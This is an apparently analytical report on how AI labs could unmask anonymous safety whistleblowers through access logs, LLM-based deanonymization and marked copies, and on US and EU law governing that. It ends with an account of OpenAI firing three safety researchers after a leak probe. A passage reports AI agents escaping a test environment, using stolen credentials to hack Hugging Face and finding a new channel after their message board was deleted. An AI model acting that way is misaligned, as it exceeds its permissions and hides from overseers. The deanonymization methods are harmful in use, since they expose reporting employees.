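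Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, gave a formula for the same problem. Let π be the probability that the true author is in the pool of candidates. The chance that a named person is the right one is then:

π × T ÷ (π × T + π × F + (1 − π) × W)

π is the probability that the author is in the pool. T is how often the system names the right person when the author is in the pool, F is how often it names a wrong person in that case, and W is how often it names anyone when the author is absent. In one experiment, researchers removed names and links from 338 Hacker News accounts and had an AI agent search the web for the people behind them. It identified 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, so T was 67% and F about 7%. If W were 30%, a figure chosen here for illustration, the person named would be the author 82% of the time when π is 80%, but 34% of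 the time when π is 20%.

These Hacker News users had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and users who do that are easier to find than most. The agent did less well with transcripts of interviews with scientists about their use of AI, where it appeared to identify nine of 33 and named the wrong person twice. But Lermen and colleagues found that being in a larger pool of people offers limited protection. When they matched LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts and required 90% of the matches to be right, their best method found 68% of people in a pool of 1,000 and 55% in a pool of 89,000. The method relied mostly on what people wrote about, including their jobs, interests and stray personal details, and less on their writing style.

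Even a mediocre method is useful when combined with a log. Suppose a model as accurate as Gloire and Mitra's is given the five suspects and picks the one the analyst already considered most likely. The probability that this person is the author rises from 40% to about 63%, if the two clues are independent and the model picks at random when none of the five is the author. That still leaves more than a one-in-three chance of accusing the wrong person. Labs now have stronger models than any in these studies, so the studies' success rates are probably lower than what labs could achieve today, but a stronger model still cannot find an author who isn't on the list it receives.

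### Individually marked copies

A lab can avoid much of this guesswork by giving every reader a slightly different copy of a document. The copies might differ in extra spaces, interchangeable words or a faint background pattern that can still be detected in a photograph of the screen. If the text has two possible versions at each of k places, there are 2^k distinct copies, so eight places are enough for 180 readers and 12 are enough for a staff of 3,000. Identifying one person among 3,000 takes about 11.6 bits of information, whether it comes from these marks or from a log search.

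Elon Musk has said that Tesla once caught a leaker by sending staff emails that looked identical but had either one or two spaces between sentences. Many colour laser printers also add a hidden grid of tiny yellow dots that encodes the machine's serial number and the time of printing. Outside researchers found such dots on the document The Intercept published, though the FBI's affidavits against Winner do not mention them.

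A copy can even acquire an identifying mark by accident. Johnson's affidavit says that Perez-Lugones took a screenshot of a report that ended with four bullet points, and that he cropped it in a way that made one of them illegible. Three days later, an article in *The Washington Post* quoted the other three. Anyone who had read the original could have quoted all four, so the omission linked the article to his copy.

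A unique mark identifies the copy that was leaked, but someone other than its owner may have leaked it. The owner may have forwarded it, left it on a printer or shown it on a screen during a meeting. An investigator who finds the mark could easily become too sure that the owner was the source. The method also fails if the disclosed text includes none of the marked passages, as when a report describes a test result without quoting the document.

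If an employee attaches a page from a marked document to a hotline report, the mark identifies the employee. The hotline's staff may not realize this, and if they forward the page to the security team to ask whether it is genuine, they disclose the employee's name without knowing it themselves.

### When logs reveal little

Access records are most likely to identify an author when the report includes facts from a document that few people opened, such as an exact test score or the details of an incident. Staff who assess catastrophic risks, the narrow group that California's law protects, are particularly easy to identify this way because even a large lab has few of them.

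Access logs are much less useful for identifying the author when many employees know the information. If 1,500 of 3,000 staff had opened the document, the log would supply one bit of identifying information and leave 10.6 to find. Employees can often complain about rushed schedules or lax security without drawing on any document. Some technical facts at OpenAI would also have had many possible sources, given the broad access to code that AsiaOne described.

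Even restricted facts can spread through conversation, which weakens the premise. In the worked example, a 20% chance that the author learned of the test by word of mouth left the top suspect with a 40% probability of being the author. If that chance were 50%, the probability would be 25%, and at 80% it would be 10%. An investigator has to guess the chance of word of mouth, because most conversations leave no record. The guess will tend to be too low, because the investigator sees only the people in the log.

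Even if every employee knew the facts in a report, records of its submission can identify the author. A lab's network log may show that only one laptop connected to the hotline's page in the minute before the report arrived. That record alone can supply all 11.6 bits needed to identify the author. It can also point to the wrong person, because whoever was using the laptop may only have been reading the reporting policy while someone else submitted the form. Hiring an outside firm to run the hotline does not solve this, because the lab's network still records the connection to the firm's website. The lab would have to exclude the hotline's address from its network and laptop logs, which should weaken theft detection only slightly if the form accepts only short text.

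## What labs promise and what the law requires about a reporting employee's identity

Whether a lab may search its records for an author depends on what it has promised its staff and on the law where they work. The promises are hard to compare, because a lab that offers "anonymous reporting" may mean any of four things:

- We will not ask who you are.
- We will not try to find out.
- We are unable to find out.
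- We will not punish you if we do find out.

A lab can keep a promise not to ask who filed a report by using a web form without a name field. A promise not to try to identify the employee is harder to keep, because everyone who can search the logs has to follow it, including analysts who may never have heard of the hotline. A lab can truthfully say it is unable to identify the employee only if none of its records point to them, which is seldom the case when it logs document access and network traffic. A promise not to punish the employee is still useful after they have been identified, and it is the promise the law most often backs.

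### What the labs have published

OpenAI publishes the whole of its Raising Concerns Policy, which applies to contractors and interns as well as employees. The version that OpenAI (2026) issued in January compares with the four promises like this:

| Promise | OpenAI's words | What the words leave open |
|---|---|---|
| We will not ask | Meeting an investigator "would be your choice" | In South Korea, OpenAI may confirm who reported workplace or sexual harassment |
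| We will not try to find out | "we will respect your request for anonymity" | Nothing forbids a search of access logs, messages or network records |
| We are unable to find out | "we have no way to access the metadata to determine your identity" | The claim concerns reports made through the hotline, and OpenAI keeps other records |
| We will not punish you | "OpenAI strictly prohibits Retaliation" | Retaliation "does not include honest feedback or performance management" |

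The claim about metadata is probably true of OpenAI's hotline, the Integrity Line. The hotline runs on an outside supplier's website, and a supplier can keep its server records from the client. But the policy contains no commitment about the logs of OpenAI's own laptops and network. An employee could easily mistake the sentence for the much broader claim that nobody at OpenAI can identify them.

Security staff have a formal role in handling reports at OpenAI. Employees may take concerns about misconduct to a team called Global Security Investigations, and Security is one of four teams that typically lead inquiries into suspected violations. The post announcing the policy also lists Security among the teams that handle such reports (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's Compliance team reviews AI safety concerns with subject experts, which keeps those concerns further from the people who search logs. However,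 OpenAI classes an intentional breach of its safety policies as misconduct, so Security may investigate an employee's report that colleagues deliberately skipped a required test. OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before assigning a case, but doesn't state in the policy whether an open leak investigation on the same subject would count as one.

OpenAI also promises to share what it learns on a "strict need-to-know basis". This limits gossip but does little to prevent a search for the employee who made the report, because the company decides who needs to know and an investigator can usually give a reason for needing the information.

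These promises don't cover employees who talk to journalists. OpenAI's policy protects staff who report to a government body in good faith, and they don't have to tell the company first. But it lists "media leaks" as an example of misconduct, which gives investigators a written reason to look for an employee who tells a newspaper the same facts that a colleague reported to the hotline. The policy's EU appendix acknowledges that the law there protects some public disclosures.

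In the appendix, OpenAI also makes a stronger promise to staff in EU countries where it has at least 50 employees. It promises not to disclose a reporting person's identity, or information from which someone could deduce it, to anyone except authorised personnel. The main policy has no equivalent, so employees covered by the appendix have a more precise assurance than colleagues in San Francisco.

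Employees may be unable to enforce a lab's internal policies in court. AIWI warns that such policies create no enforceable rights unless they do so explicitly and the employment contract doesn't disclaim them. It also cites research in which internal whistleblowers made up over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal law, and suggests that reporting internally may raise the risk of retaliation. The figure alone isn't evidence of that, because if nine in ten whistleblowers report internally first, they would make up nine in ten retaliation cases even if external reporting were just as risky.

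Anthropic has published a narrower policy that covers breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for testing and securing its more dangerous models. Other internal policies cover other concerns. According to AIWI, Anthropic believes the law protects employees who report such breaches internally, but AIWI had not yet established which law Anthropic meant. Anthropic also promises to check its compliance through "ongoing monitoring, and both internal and external reviews". An outside reviewer could in principle check whether anyone had searched the logs to identify who wrote a report, but AIWI had no details of what the reviews measure.

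*Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, lists the topics Anthropic covered in its survey answers. They include who may report, technical protections for confidentiality, outside reporting and retaliation, but not limits on searching staff records. Since October 2024, Anthropic's scaling policy has also provided for staff to notify the responsible officer anonymously. The published descriptions therefore support a promise not to ask who is reporting and not to punish them, but don't establish a promise not to search staff records.

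xAI has a policy but told the institute that it keeps the text private. Its stated reason, in a survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025) in July, was that the policy "only applies to xAI employees". That doesn't help a contractor or a job applicant who wants to know what happens to people who report. xAI gave the same answer about publication in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) that November, so outsiders cannot check its wording against any of the four promises.

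The only public policies on reporting at Google DeepMind and Meta are general corporate codes of conduct. Google's code bars retaliation against workers who report possible violations and directs them to a helpline, and Meta's also bars retaliation. Both corporate groups are publicly traded, so the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires their audit committees to accept confidential, anonymous submissions from employees, but only about accounting and auditing, which excludes a report of a failed safety test. Before Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy, AIWI named OpenAI as the only AI company that had made its own public.

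### California's anonymous channel

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to provide a "reasonable internal process" through which a covered employee "may anonymously disclose information". The requirement applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had, with their affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

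It covers a small group. FindLaw (2026) reproduces the definition from the state's Labor Code: "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Those incidents include harm from stolen weights and death or injury from a loss of control over a model. An engineer who trains models and sees a concealed test result may fall outside the definition, and a contractor probably does. An employee outside it can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected legal violations, including violations of SB 53. That law doesn't give them an anonymous channel, and it doesn't help if the danger they noticed breaks no law.

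Covered employees may use the channel to report two things. The first is that the lab's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The second is that the lab has broken the law's transparency rules, for example by ignoring its own published safety framework. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) criticises the catastrophic threshold as too high, with some reason, but that threshold doesn't apply to the second kind of report. An employee who sees a lab skip a test that its framework requires can report it without predicting a catastrophe.

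The lab must send the reporting employee a monthly update on its investigation and on what it has done in response. For anonymous safety concerns, OpenAI's policy promises only that Compliance will follow up and tell the employee when its review has concluded. Monthly updates make it harder for a lab to ignore a report, but they also give the employee a reason to check the inbox every month, and each visit from a work device can add an entry to the network log.

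Every quarter, the lab must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses an officer or director, the lab doesn't have to share it with that person. But the text, as FindLaw (2026) reproduces it, doesn't forbid an accused officer from seeing the report or from asking the security team who opened a certain document. The exception also doesn't cover senior managers who are neither officers nor directors, who may include the head of the team the report criticizes.

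SB 53 doesn't require the lab to remove identifying details before it circulates a report. It does require the Attorney General, from 2027, to publish annual anonymised summaries of employee reports and leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality. Employee reports are also exempt from requests under the state's public records law. But when the Attorney General passes a report to other agencies, officials must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, with no mention of the risk of identifying the employee who wrote it.

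**SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid a lab from trying to identify who wrote an anonymous report.** The law doesn't define "anonymously". An employee could argue that a process isn't anonymous if the company is free to search its logs as soon as a report arrives. This seems the better reading, since the law is meant to encourage reports. A lab could answer that it provided a form with no name field, and that the law requires only a "reasonable" process.

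The ban on retaliation does little to stop an employer from searching for the employee who made a report. California's Supreme Court held in 2005, in a discrimination case against L'Oréal, that an employer's act counts as retaliation only if it materially affects the terms or conditions of someone's job. Searching an access log, which the employee may never find out about, probably doesn't meet that test.

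SB 53 gives an employee who is punished after reporting a fairly favourable standard of proof. They must show that the report was a contributing factor, and the lab must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same without the report. A court can also order the lab to stop while the case continues, and must consider whether the lab's conduct would frighten other employees into silence. An anonymous author faces an earlier obstacle, because the lab can maintain that nobody knew who had written the report. The best evidence to the contrary would be a record of who searched the logs and when, but SB 53 doesn't require labs to keep one.

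### Europe's duty of confidentiality

The EU's Whistleblower Directive (European Union, 2019) requires companies with 50 or more workers to run an internal reporting channel. Each member state decides whether that channel must accept anonymous reports, but the directive imposes a duty of confidentiality that SB 53 lacks. Only the authorised staff who receive or follow up on reports may learn a whistleblower's identity, unless the whistleblower explicitly consents. The same restriction applies to other information from which someone could deduce that identity "directly or indirectly".

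Those words cover much of what makes re-identification possible. SB 53 does not prohibit hotline staff from sending the security team an individually marked page to check. Doing so would breach the directive unless the company had authorised the team's members to follow up on reports. The directive also requires the person or department that follows up to be impartial, which would be hard to say of a security team trying to identify the author.

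The wording is weaker against a search that starts outside the reporting channel. An executive might learn of a concern from a regulator's questions, guess that an employee had complained, and ask security who had read the relevant document, all without the hotline disclosing anything. An employee could still argue that an internal channel is not "secure", as the directive requires, if people outside it can work out who used it. The employee could also argue that the search was an attempt to hinder reporting, which the directive penalises. Both arguments are plausible, but neither is as strong as an express ban would be.

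Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, a company must keep a reporting employee's identity confidential even during its own leak investigation. It can be disclosed without the employee's consent only when EU or national law requires this, as a necessary and proportionate obligation, in an investigation by national authorities or in court proceedings. Even then, the authorities should normally tell the employee first and explain their reasons in writing.

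Member states must set "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties for breaching confidentiality, separate from those for retaliation. Germany allows a fine of up to €50,000 for a deliberate or reckless breach. The sum alone would hardly deter a company whose training runs cost tens of millions, but it may matter more to an individual analyst, who has a reason to refuse an improper request.

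An employee who reports anonymously and is later identified is still protected against retaliation under the EU directive. If the employee shows that they made a report and then suffered a detriment, a court must presume retaliation, and the employer must justify its actions. The employee doesn't first have to prove that the employer knew who wrote the report, which a plaintiff in California may in practice have to do. The directive also lists a negative performance assessment as a possible form of retaliation, so in the EU OpenAI could not rely on its policy's exemption for performance management. No contract or company policy can waive these rights.

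The directive matters more to AI labs now that its protection against retaliation covers reports of AI Act infringements. Article 87 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87* reproduces, applies the directive to these reports. Until 2 August 2026, as eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explained, the protection did not automatically cover them, and confidentiality was the main safeguard. The Future of Life Institute cautions that some member states may be slow to put the change into national law.

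On the same date, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists its powers, which include demanding documents, obtaining access to models and imposing fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A report to the Commission's AI Office can therefore lead to an order. The directive protects people who report to EU bodies on the same terms as those who go to national authorities, and the Commission says the AI Office has documented procedures for protecting their identities. Those procedures bind only the AI Office and don't cover the lab's own logs.

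The directive protects reports of breaches, so it may not protect an employee who is worried about something lawful. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, temporarily widened this gap. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reported that month. The directive also applies only within the EU. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where British whistleblowing law protects workers from retaliation but doesn't impose the directive's general duty of confidentiality on employers.

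### Securities law and the federal bill

US securities law comes closest to making it an offence to search for the reporting employee. Rule 21F-17(a) of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids anyone to "take any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with its staff about a possible securities violation. The SEC has enforced the rule against private companies as well as listed ones.

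In 2017, the SEC used the rule against HomeStreet, a Seattle bank. The bank had assumed that an employee's complaint prompted an SEC inquiry, and it tried to find out who had complained. It suggested to one person that it might refuse to pay their legal costs, depending on their answer. HomeStreet agreed to pay $500,000 to settle this charge and an accounting charge. The case shows that the SEC considers a search for the source relevant, but it also involved the threat over legal costs and severance agreements that made departing staff give up whistleblower awards. A lab that quietly searched its access log and took no further action could argue that it had impeded nobody.

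*Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the rule came up in a complaint that OpenAI employees filed in July 2024. The employees alleged that the company's agreements required staff to get consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive rewards that Congress intended for whistleblowers. To bring AI safety within securities law, they argued that a company misleads its investors if it fails to keep its public safety commitments. Wilson and colleagues point out that this argument would not protect staff at a lab that had made no such commitments.

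The securities rule covers communication with the SEC, so it doesn't protect a report to an internal hotline. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. So an employee who follows a lab's advice and goes to the hotline first may have less federal protection than one who goes straight to the SEC.

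A separate federal law gives employees immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. Labs sometimes object that whistleblower protection would expose their secrets, but Wilson and colleagues answer that such disclosures needn't reach competitors. Safety test findings may not even be trade secrets. The immunity covers only the disclosure, so the company may still investigate who made it.

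The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has been before Congress since Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025. It would protect employees who tell the government, or their own company, about a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) notes that the bill also covers security flaws through which outsiders could steal model weights. The bill would therefore give clearer protection than SB 53 does to the OpenAI staff who complained about lax controls. Disclosures to the media would probably remain unprotected.

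In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical provisions as an amendment to the annual defence bill. According to Sayidali and colleagues, that version covers contractors as well as employees. The amendment was still awaiting a vote when they wrote in August.

Even if Congress passes these protections, a lab could still search its records to find out who wrote a report. Bullock and Arnold count the original bill's lack of affirmative obligations as a merit. Companies need only refrain from retaliating, which makes the bill easier to pass and keeps compliance costs low. But it contains neither a duty of confidentiality like Europe's nor an anonymous reporting channel like California's.

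### Limits on monitoring itself

Most of this law applies only after someone has reported. Separate laws limit what an employer may collect or read in the first place, whatever the purpose.

Section 980 of the California Labor Code bars employers from asking employees to share the passwords to their personal social media accounts, open those accounts in the employer's presence, or hand over the contents. It defines "social media" broadly enough to include personal email, text messages and photographs.

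The section has a large exception: an employer keeps its existing right to ask for personal content that it reasonably believes is relevant to an investigation of misconduct or lawbreaking, provided it uses the content only for that investigation or a related proceeding. The section doesn't repeat this exception for passwords. Since OpenAI's policy classes media leaks as misconduct, a leak investigation would seem to qualify, and the exception bears directly on the inspection of phones at OpenAI. The section forbids an employer to punish someone for refusing an unlawful request, but it gives no such protection to an employee who refuses a request that falls within the exception.

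Employees have almost no protection on work devices. Section 980 expressly allows an employer to demand the password to a laptop or phone it issued. Federal law on stored communications also exempts the company that provides the service, so a lab can generally read messages on its own systems.

California's consumer privacy law has covered employees' data since 2023. A large employer must tell staff which categories of personal information it collects, why it collects them, and how long it intends to keep each one or how it will set that period. Its use of the data must also be reasonably necessary and proportionate to those purposes. A lab's staff should therefore know more about its logs than the public does. An employee might argue that a log collected to catch thieves shouldn't be used to identify the author of a hotline report, but that argument would be harder to make if the lab had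 disclosed a purpose as broad as "security and investigations".

The US National Labor Relations Act forbids employers to interfere with employees' "concerted activities", meaning action they take together for mutual aid or protection. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, has long treated spying on such activity, or giving staff the impression of spying, as unlawful interference. The Act applies even without a union, so several researchers who draft a joint letter about their workload or their confidentiality agreements may well be protected. It doesn't protect supervisors or independent contractors, and it usually doesn't protect an employee who reports alone and only on their own behalf.

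A warning about danger to the public may also fall outside the Act. In a 2004 decision about the Orchard Park nursing home in New York, the board held that two employees' call to a state hotline about excessive heat was unprotected, because they had acted out of concern for the patients and not for their own working conditions. A researcher who warns that a model could help someone build a weapon is in much the same position, although adding a complaint about pressure on staff could change the result. In a 2022 memo, the board's general counsel proposed treating some intrusive electronic monitoring as presumptively unlawful. The board never adopted the proposal, and a new acting general counsel withdrew the memo in February 2025.

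European law requires more of employers before they read staff messages. The leading case is *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2017. A company had dismissed an engineer after monitoring his messenger account for about a week and printing his exchanges with his fiancée and his brother. The court found, by 11 votes to 6, that Romania's courts had failed to protect his private life. They should have asked whether the company had warned him beforehand, how far it had intruded, whether it had a legitimate reason, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

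Under the judgment, reading the content of messages requires a stronger justification than monitoring their flow. The search of chat archives that reduced 24 suspects to five in the earlier example would therefore need a much better reason than checking a permissions list. The convention behind the judgment also applies in Britain.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also bars a company that collects personal data for one specified purpose from using it for an incompatible one. The most serious breaches carry fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. A lab that logs document access to detect theft would have to explain why using those logs to find the author of a safety report is compatible with that purpose. It could plausibly do so if it suspected that the author had also sent files to a rival, but it would struggle if all it had was an unwelcome report. This rule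 is the closest current law comes to limiting log searches themselves. It protects only staff whose data the regulation covers, and they can't challenge a search unless they learn of it.

### Insider security and reporting in the same texts

SB 53 requires a lab to publish how it protects its weights from "internal or external parties" and to provide an anonymous reporting channel. The first duty is in California's Business and Professions Code and the second is in its Labor Code. No clause explains what a lab should do when the records it keeps to protect its weights would reveal who used the channel. The law also lets a lab redact its published framework to protect its cybersecurity, provided it describes and justifies the redactions, so even a lab that had written about its insider monitoring there could withhold the details.

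The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves the same question open. The code is voluntary, but signing it gives a lab a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the relevant passages, and Meta declined to sign.

That chapter calls for signatories to guard against insider threats, for instance by checking the backgrounds of people who could obtain unreleased weights and by training staff to recognise and report suspicious behaviour. Its examples of a healthy risk culture include telling workers every year about the company's whistleblower policy and not retaliating against those who take information about systemic risks to the authorities. The chapter doesn't explain whether staff trained to report a colleague's unusual reading should make an exception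 if the colleague is preparing a safety report.

The two aims conflict less in these texts than in practice. The insider measures in both texts focus on model weights, and a lab can monitor the copying of weights without recording who reads its safety evaluations. If a lab does keep such records, neither text requires it to let its security team search them at will, so it could probably restrict those searches and still comply with both.

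A large lab could use SB 53 to make the restriction binding. The law already requires the lab to describe its internal governance practices in a published framework. If the lab fails to follow that framework, it faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can pursue. If the lab wrote in the framework that nobody may search staff records for the author of a safety report without outside approval, an unapproved search could expose it to that penalty.

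## When a leak investigation reaches people who raised safety concerns

OpenAI's reporting policy contained no such limit in September 2026, when the company's security staff asked three safety researchers to unlock their personal phones while looking for the source of a leak about a new model. Within weeks, the company had dismissed all three. It has described its reasons only in general terms, and the researchers dispute them. It is still unclear whether OpenAI dismissed them for mishandling its secrets or for disagreeing with it, partly because several quite different acts can look the same to an investigator.

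### Four acts that leave similar records

An employee who passes restricted information to someone else may be stealing it, leaking it to the press, making a protected disclosure, or doing ordinary work with outsiders that the company later says it never authorised. Investigators need different evidence to identify each.

| Act | Who receives the information | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
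| Theft | A rival, a foreign government or the employee's own account | Bulk copying, a payment, a job offer or a concealed second employer |
| Leak to the press | A journalist | Contact with the journalist before publication, or a published detail that only one person had |
| Protected disclosure | A regulator, a lawyer or the company itself | The text of the report and the address it went to |
| Disputed work with outsiders | An evaluator, an academic or a researcher at another lab | The contract with the outsider, the policy in force at the time and what managers approved |

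An access log records which account opened a file and when, but it contains almost no evidence of who received the information, why it was shared, or whether a manager had given verbal permission. Suppose an engineer opens a document about a model's design on Monday afternoon and sends someone a summary from a personal phone that evening. The log would have the same entry if the engineer had read the document and gone home without sharing anything.

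If an engineer sends the same test result to a regulator and a newspaper, the law may protect the message to the regulator but not the one to the newspaper. An investigator who asks only whether information left the company will count both as breaches.

The missing evidence of permission is mostly in the company's own files, such as contracts, old versions of policies and managers' emails, which investigators can check without searching anyone's belongings. Evidence of what an employee sent may be only on the employee's phone, next to any messages to a lawyer, a journalist or a regulator. Reading those messages is the step most likely to uncover a protected disclosure unrelated to the investigation, even if it seems like the fairest way to clear a suspect.

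### From the Hugging Face incident to the phones

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to hack Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. The agents wanted information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story. OpenAI had already deleted a message board where its agents were sharing methods, but they soon found another way to communicate, The Decoder reported.

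OpenAI brought in METR to investigate the break-in and made Tomek Korbak, one of its safety researchers, the technical contact. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had six days of access. Nolan noted that critics thought OpenAI had given METR too little time and material. METR published a detailed report in late August. On 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked in a letter whether OpenAI had restricted the information available to the two organisations. Three days later, chief executive Sam Altman publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.

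The leak OpenAI was investigating concerned a different matter. On 1 September, The Information published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly improved its performance but made its reasoning harder for people to follow. Many safety checks depend on reading a model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes out before answering, and they catch less if the model does more of its reasoning in a form people can't read.

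Korbak and his colleagues Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni were among those most likely to object to such a design. Before joining OpenAI, they had started a position paper on keeping chains of thought readable, with co-authors from across the industry. At OpenAI, Korbak had studied why Astra-class models were harder to monitor. Balesni was trying to get several companies to commit to preserving monitoring, and Wang co-led the programme that prepared safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

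OpenAI treated the Astra article as a possible leak and tried to trace its source, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarised reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*. In September, security staff called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI has not said whether it used its leak-finding version of ChatGPT.

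Security found that some of the three had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher who has worked at Redwood. The company suspected them of sending Greenblatt details of its model designs. The three deny breaking any rules, and Greenblatt has also denied the allegation.

### The dismissals and the statements that followed

Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. Forlini reported that Korbak was told verbally that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR.

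OpenAI dismissed the researchers between Monday 28 September and Thursday 1 October, though published accounts differ on the date. Free Press Journal gives 1 October, but that is also the day *The Wall Street Journal* broke the news. The researchers' letter, published on Thursday 8 October, dates the dismissals to "last week". So does the company's statement of the following day, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

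On 9 October, at least eight days after the dismissals, the FBI arrested the engineer accused of bugging an OpenAI conference room. Free Press Journal also wrongly places the dismissals after this arrest. Staff had found the recorder on 30 September, so OpenAI's security team was dealing with both matters in the same week, but nobody has reported a connection between them.

OpenAI first said that the three staff had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information*). A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the three had given an outside group that tests AI models details about the company, including some about how its systems are built. Congressman Greg Casar wrote that it looked as though OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers" and promised to demand an explanation.

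Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the three bodies that oversee safety at the company. They denied wrongdoing and asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to keep its models monitorable, and to write down how staff may work with external safety organisations. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that they followed a significant breach of trust.

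The phone searches became public two weeks later. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (Mercer, 2026) dates *The Wall Street Journal*'s report on them to 22 October. The report added that OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved channel but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) appeared under the same headline the next day. By early December, neither side had published the messages or the internal rules in dispute, and apparently no court or regulator had ruled on the case.

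### The case for OpenAI

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to investigate, since a short message about a model's design can do as much damage as a stolen file. If an employee discusses a design in disappearing messages on a personal phone, the company can't check what was shared and has to rely on what the employee remembers and chooses to tell it.

Inviting METR into the company also did not let each employee decide what METR should see. A lab can agree to an outside audit more readily if it controls the terms, and it may well restrict the next audit if it finds staff handing over extra material. OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three, with a number of clear violations. It gave no details, but employers often say little about individual dismissals, to protect privacy or because they expect a lawsuit, so its silence is weak evidence that it lacks proof.

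The disappearing messages are weaker evidence for OpenAI's case than they seem. Suppose investigators think there is a 20% chance that a researcher has leaked a design. If 90% of leakers would turn on disappearing messages, and so would half of the innocent researchers who talk shop on Signal, finding the setting turned on raises the probability to about 31%. These figures are illustrative, but people who study AI security may well delete chats from habit. Deletion can also hurt an innocent researcher by destroying messages that might have shown a conversation was harmless.

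### The case for the researchers

Korbak says in his defence that "talking to METR was my job". OpenAI had given him that job in an unprecedented investigation, and Korbak and colleagues wrote that the company was still developing its policies during the work. If they are right, Korbak had to judge what METR needed before anyone had written the rule he allegedly broke.

Nolan, citing Bloomberg, described some of the information as concerning the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, while *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it concerned the design of OpenAI's models. METR was investigating agents that had escaped from a test environment, and it could hardly do so without learning how OpenAI had built that environment. It had much less obvious need for the design of an unreleased model. OpenAI hasn't said publicly which kind of information it means, and Korbak's defence is far stronger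 if it means the infrastructure.

Balesni was working on a commitment that several companies would make together, and negotiating it required talking to people outside his own company. He says he discussed the work with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. However, the letter is a little vague about permission. It refers to an "understanding" that senior people supported the work, but an executive can support a project without approving each document shared outside the company.

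Wang's account is the easiest to check, and it shows how little one can learn from a log entry alone. She said OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her access to the mailbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked IT to remove it, but IT failed to, and the executive's messages kept appearing in her own inbox without a clear label. She opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

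A mail log would show Wang's account opening a confidential message addressed to somebody else, whether she did it by accident or to snoop. OpenAI could find out which without unlocking a phone, because it should also have timestamped records of the original grant of access, her requests to IT and her message to the executive. If those records match her explanation, the log entry is evidence of a fault in the company's own controls. If she opened dozens of such messages over several weeks, her explanation fails.

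All three deny being The Information's source. They argue that they had no motive, because the article undermined their efforts to persuade companies to limit designs that people can't monitor. This is plausible but not decisive, since someone who shared their worries but had less patience might have leaked the story because of those worries. OpenAI's published statements don't accuse them of the leak, which is a better point in their favour. The investigation seems to have started with a leak to a newspaper and ended with dismissals over other conduct.

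They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. Mercer reported that OpenAI has since said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. That is some evidence against the fear, although the company gave no date.

### Whether the law protected what they did

Casar called the researchers whistleblowers, but they defend themselves by saying their work was authorised. A whistleblower usually claims a right to disclose something against the company's wishes, whereas Korbak and Balesni say the company wanted them to talk to outsiders.

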